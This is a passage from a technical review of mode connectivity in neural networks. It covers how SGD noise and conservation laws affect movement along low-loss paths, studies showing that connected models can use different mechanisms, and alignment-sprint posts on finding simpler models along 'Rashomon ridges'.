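| Contrastive image–text model | Yes, in training loss | No test found | No test found | Flickr30k, one pair | *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* |
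| Physics-informed networks | Yes | High barrier | No test found | Two-dimensional elasticity problem; the results in this row are for the one-dimensional equation, one pair per loss | Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard |

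## What a flat path says about training and about the models on it

Path-finding programs are given both ends of a path, but training starts from one random point and follows the gradient. The gradient is zero on a flat valley floor, so it can't move a network along the path. The noise in stochastic gradient descent can still move the network, but experiments suggest that it tends to return the network to the nearest end.

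### Noise in a valley of uneven width

Consider a valley with the loss

V(x, y) = ½ g(y) x².

The valley floor is the line x = 0, where the loss is zero for every y. The curvature g(y) sets the steepness of the walls, so the valley is narrow where g is large. We then add random kicks of strength T, which in stochastic gradient descent is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

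On the floor itself, no force acts along y. But when a kick moves the network sideways, the gradient along y becomes ½g′(y)x², which has the same sign on both sides of the floor. Every sideways displacement therefore pushes the network towards the wider part of the valley. The displacements have variance T/g(y), so the average drift is

dy/dt = −(T/2) · g′(y)/g(y),

as if the floor had a height of (T/2) ln g(y). For example, if g(y) = e^(2y), the drift is −T everywhere. With T = 0.01, the network moves one unit towards the wide end in 100 units of time, on average. Without noise it never moves.

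In the long run, the network spends time at each y in proportion to 1/√g(y), so it spends a tenth as much time at a place with 100 times the curvature. A large network has many steep directions, and their effects multiply. If 1,000 directions are each 10% more curved at one place than at another, the network spends 1.1^500, or about 5 × 10²⁰, times as long at the flatter place. This ratio does not depend on T, so on a level floor more noise speeds up the drift without changing where the network ends up. On a slightly sloping floor, enough noise can push the network uphill.

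This model comes from *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, by Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab. Their formula for the drift omits the factor of ½, which changes the drift's size but not its direction.

### Drift along paths between image classifiers

Di Carlo's group looked for the same effect in Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They joined pairs of networks with AutoNEB, the elastic-band program, and measured the curvature of the loss along each path. The loss fell a little between the first image and the second, then stayed about level. The curvature kept rising towards the interior of the path, so the lower loss cannot fully explain it.

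Shorter weight vectors might explain part of the higher curvature along the path. Blends of two independently trained networks tend to have shorter weight vectors than either network. With batch normalisation, the overall scale of the weights feeding a normalised layer does not affect the output, but halving those weights makes the loss four times as curved in their directions. The drift would still be real, because gradient descent responds to curvature whatever its cause.

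To observe the drift directly, the group placed networks on a path and resumed training. Ordinary training soon moves the weights sideways off the path, so they took 15 normal steps, projected the weights back onto the nearest segment, and repeated. Projecting after every step would have removed the sideways fluctuations that cause the drift.

Networks that started between the second and third images slid back to the nearby endpoint, even though the loss rises slightly on the way. Those that started nearer the middle of the path took longer. Smaller batches and larger learning rates sped up the drift, even when time was measured as the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The drift was also stronger with Adam and Nesterov momentum than with plain gradient descent.

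*Entropic Confinement* calls the rise in curvature an entropic barrier. Unlike at a usual barrier, the loss stays low, so a network could cross it, though this is very unlikely. However, the experiment restricts the network to one path, and AutoNEB does not look for wide paths. The paper acknowledges that the choice of path could bias the result.

Curvature shows a similar bump along the straight lines between sibling networks, which share the first part of their training. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the bump persists in siblings that separate late enough to have almost no loss barrier between them. The ratio of the highest to the lowest value along the line becomes larger for curvature than for loss. The group takes this as evidence that curvature matters more late in training, but these ratios do not measure how strongly curvature or loss affects training.

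### Quantities that training cannot change

Training can also fail to use a flat path for a reason that has nothing to do with noise. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, rescaling a neuron's incoming weights w against its outgoing weights a does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction:

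w·∇_w L − a·∇_a L = 0.

It follows that the quantity

c = ‖w‖² − ‖a‖²

keeps its initial value for every neuron throughout training.

The same law holds for the one-neuron network with loss (ab − 1)². Its solutions with positive weights form a continuous curve, but a run that starts at a = 1, b = 0 has c = 1, so the only solution it can reach is a ≈ 1.27, b ≈ 0.79. The curve is a flat path from this solution to the others, but gradient flow never moves along it.

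A negative c can do more harm if the network has a single output. The outgoing weight a is then a single number, and since a² = ‖w‖² + |c| is always at least |c|, a cannot change sign. With n such neurons and more than one input, the weight settings that share the same values of c form 2ⁿ disconnected pieces. Up to reordering and rescaling the neurons, there are n + 1 distinct kinds of piece.

Nurisso and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the target −(x₁ + x₂), for inputs between 0 and 1. They gave a network two hidden neurons, each with a positive output weight and c = −0.1. Its output can never become negative, so its lowest possible mean squared error is 7/6, which it reaches by outputting zero. When they gave the second neuron c = +0.1 instead, that neuron's output weight changed sign and the network learned the task.

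The stuck network is not in a spurious valley. Once both neurons output zero on all the data, an output weight can change from positive to negative without changing the loss, and the incoming weights can then adjust to bring the error down to zero. Training stops on the flat part of this path because the gradient there is zero.

In a test on the breast-cancer data with two to nine hidden neurons, average test loss fell as more neurons started with positive c. The obstruction is probably rare in practice. Standard initialisation makes negative values of c unlikely when the network has many inputs and a wide hidden layer, and networks with several inputs and several outputs do not have the obstruction. Larger steps, noisy gradients, Adam and weight decay also break the conservation law.

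### Spikes, and the optimiser's choice of minima

Gradient descent is more likely to reach some parts of the low-loss region than others. *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) explores this region with a Monte Carlo method, which changes the weights at random but favours low loss, more strongly at lower temperatures. The network has 1,000 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. Each neuron receives a separate set of 20 inputs, so the neurons are not interchangeable. The output weights are fixed, and the task is to learn random labels.

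The difficulty of the task depends on α, the number of examples per weight. Gradient descent stops finding perfect solutions at about α = 1.8, although they exist up to about 2.65. Near α = 1.8, a sampler at low temperature stayed close to whichever solution it started from. To look for connections, the group ran two copies from different solutions and penalised them for moving further apart than their closest approach so far. The copies met even though the penalty did not pull them together, with no training errors and no significant loss barrier on the way.

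The meeting points from different runs were more alike than the original solutions. Zambon and colleagues therefore describe the low-loss region as spiky, with gradient descent ending in the spikes and winding paths connecting them through a compact centre. At higher temperatures the sampler stayed away from this centre, which suggests that its volume is relatively small. As in the uneven valley, random motion can be unlikely to follow a path even when one exists.

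At α = 0.2, with a ninth as many examples, the sampler no longer got trapped. At the lowest temperatures, the barriers also vanished on the direct paths between samples (arcs along which the weight vector's length stays constant). A calculation for very wide networks indicates that the solutions form a star shape. Solutions that classify every example by a large margin have direct error-free paths to all the others, while typical solutions with no margin have no such paths between them.

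The group repeated the numerical study on photographs of cats and dogs, again just below the limit of gradient descent. The region was still spiky, but its centre was larger and the loss was more rugged. This is some evidence that the spikes do not depend on random data, though the network is much simpler than a modern image classifier.

Different optimisers also end in different parts of the landscape. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four small networks on handwritten digits with stochastic gradient descent and with a quasi-Newton method, which estimates curvature and uses the whole training set at each step. They kept 48 solutions from each method and searched for paths between 300 random pairs in each set. To find a path, they added ten sine waves to the straight line between each pair and adjusted the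 coefficients to lower the loss at 50 points.

The paths between solutions found by stochastic gradient descent had lower peaks than those between quasi-Newton solutions in three of the four networks. The exception was an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), which showed little overfitting. The difference remained when Yu and Morozov stopped training at the lowest test loss. With longer training, the quasi-Newton method reached much lower training loss but overfitted in the other three networks.

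The two methods differ in their use of curvature as well as in their batches, so these results do not isolate the effect of noise. The quasi-Newton solutions were also farther apart, so paths built from the same ten sine waves had to span longer distances. A harder search could therefore explain part of the difference in peak height.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even a path that training could follow may lead to a network that works differently. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuned copies of BERT, a pretrained language model. The copies had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, and differed only in the random seed, which set the initial output layer and the order of the data.

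The copies performed similarly on ordinary test data, but some relied on a shortcut. A model that only compares words may conclude from "The dog scared the cat" that "The dog was scared by the cat". HANS, a diagnostic test, exposes such shortcuts. Juneja and colleagues took the five copies with the best scores on the word-overlap part of HANS and the five with the worst. Straight lines connected the copies within each group well, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier in the ordinary validation loss.

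Grouping a larger collection of copies by the highest barrier on any part of the line between each pair produced two clusters. Models in the larger cluster seemed to use sentence structure, with some shortcuts of their own, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The clusters predicted performance on HANS much better than the sharpness of the minima did. Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed clusters that generalised differently. Longer training on that task moved some models from near the boundary into the larger cluster, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it.

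The two clusters also differed in ordinary accuracy, so the barrier may not reflect strategy alone. The group tried to match the neurons within each attention head and found no order better than the original, although a better alignment may exist. Since they tested only straight lines, a curved path could still join the clusters.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found curved paths between image classifiers that rely on different evidence. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image and placed it so that its position revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box's position, while networks trained on the original images ignored it. A quadratic curve joined the two kinds of network at low loss, but a straight line did not, even after neuron matching.

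Accuracy changed along the curve when the experimenters moved the box at random or replaced the image behind it. Any path between two such networks must show some change, because only one of them is sensitive to the box. Whether the path is flat therefore depends on the data used to measure the loss.

Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if they ignore the same changes to the input. They conjecture that two minima are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss line can join them, after allowing for the symmetries of the architecture. If reordering units is the only symmetry allowed, the students with three ReLU units in an earlier section are a counterexample, because they compute the same function for every input but no ordering of their units makes the line between them flat. The conjecture can still be a useful rule for trained networks, and it could still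 hold in full if neuron splitting also counts as a symmetry.

The converse is false too. Suppose two features x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, and the correct answer is their common value. The models

f(x) = (1 − t)x₁ + t x₂, with t from 0 to 1,

form a straight line of zero loss. But if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 on a new input, the output falls from 1 to −1 along the line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how networks work internally, also cautions that two models without a barrier between them may use different mechanisms. In *Flat oceans*, even sibling networks joined by low-loss lines differed visibly in their outputs.

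Lubana's group fine-tuned networks that relied on the box, using images without boxes. Small and medium learning rates usually left the networks linearly connected to their starting points and still reliant on the box, while a large learning rate created a barrier and removed the reliance. The group then applied the conjecture in a fine-tuning method designed to create a barrier on the line back to the original network. The method also trains the network to represent each class the same way with and without the box.

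The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. Scores in the last column should be low, because a network can do well there only by using the box.

| Data and share of training images with boxes | Fine-tuning | Accuracy without box | Accuracy with box moved at random | Accuracy with image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% | Ordinary | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
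| | With barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | Ordinary | 25.2% | 9.8% | 57.9% |
| | With barrier | 28.5% | 23.2% | 46.0% |

The method almost eliminated the reliance on boxes in the first case but only reduced it in the second. It also trains the model directly to be insensitive to the box, so its success supports the conjecture only indirectly, though the group found that both parts of the method mattered.

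### Moving along the ridge to a simpler model

If equally good models can work differently, some may be easier to understand than others. *Race Along Rashomon Ridge*, a post from a 2022 research sprint in AI alignment, proposed looking for these models along flat paths. Its title refers to the "Rashomon set", all the models that perform about equally well on a dataset. According to *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026), a large Rashomon set often contains an interpretable model that performs as well as any black box.

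The ridge in the proposal is the set of global minima, which the post suggests is connected and smooth in sufficiently overparameterised networks. A researcher would move along it to a network in which some neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, delete that neuron, and repeat. For example, deleting one of two identical neurons would normally change the output, but not if its outgoing weights are first added to the other neuron's.

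The post also proposes finding the dimension of the ridge by counting the zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. This count can be too high. For example, the Hessian of x² + y⁴ has one zero eigenvalue at the origin, but the origin is the function's only minimum. As a first experiment, the sprint team fitted a curve between two image classifiers with about 270,000 weights each.

In the comments, one reader objected that global minima need not be connected, and gave the example of two ReLU neurons that cannot be swapped continuously while the loss stays at zero. The reader expected that any theorem ruling out such cases would require a network much larger than its task, and doubted that advanced AI systems would meet this condition, because the world they model is larger than they are.

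The authors agreed that disconnected minima exist but replied that their claim concerned overparameterised networks and that one more neuron would connect the solutions in the example. They also suspected that disconnected minima occur mainly in artificial datasets. Another comment was that the problem returns if the task needs all three neurons. The response was that trained networks do have redundant parameters, since researchers can prune them heavily.

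The objection is correct for exact minima. In practice, a path of low loss would be enough. Such paths exist between ordinary image classifiers, though the evidence is weaker for large language models.

A follow-up by Udell, Park and NickyP (2022), *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, tested the bolder idea that all the models on a ridge share a "skeleton", the part of the network that does the essential work. The team argued that small steps at constant loss could not replace this part. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, used a penalty to shrink unneeded weights, and deleted the smallest ones. They then compared the pruned networks' outputs on handwritten digits, which neither network had seen in training. Pruning did not make the outputs more alike, and the team concluded that the data did not support a shared skeleton.

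Similarity on unfamiliar images is a crude test, but the argument behind the prediction also fails. In a comment, Charlie Steiner pointed out that unused neurons could turn into a different model, which could then switch on gradually as the original switched off. Park agreed that this could happen, and the theorem on dropout-stable networks relies on the same construction. The curves that Lubana's group found are evidence that trained networks can also change mechanism along a low-loss path.

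A simpler model found on the low-loss path could replace the original, provided it also behaves well on unusual inputs. Using it to explain the original is much riskier, because the two models may reach the same answers in different ways.
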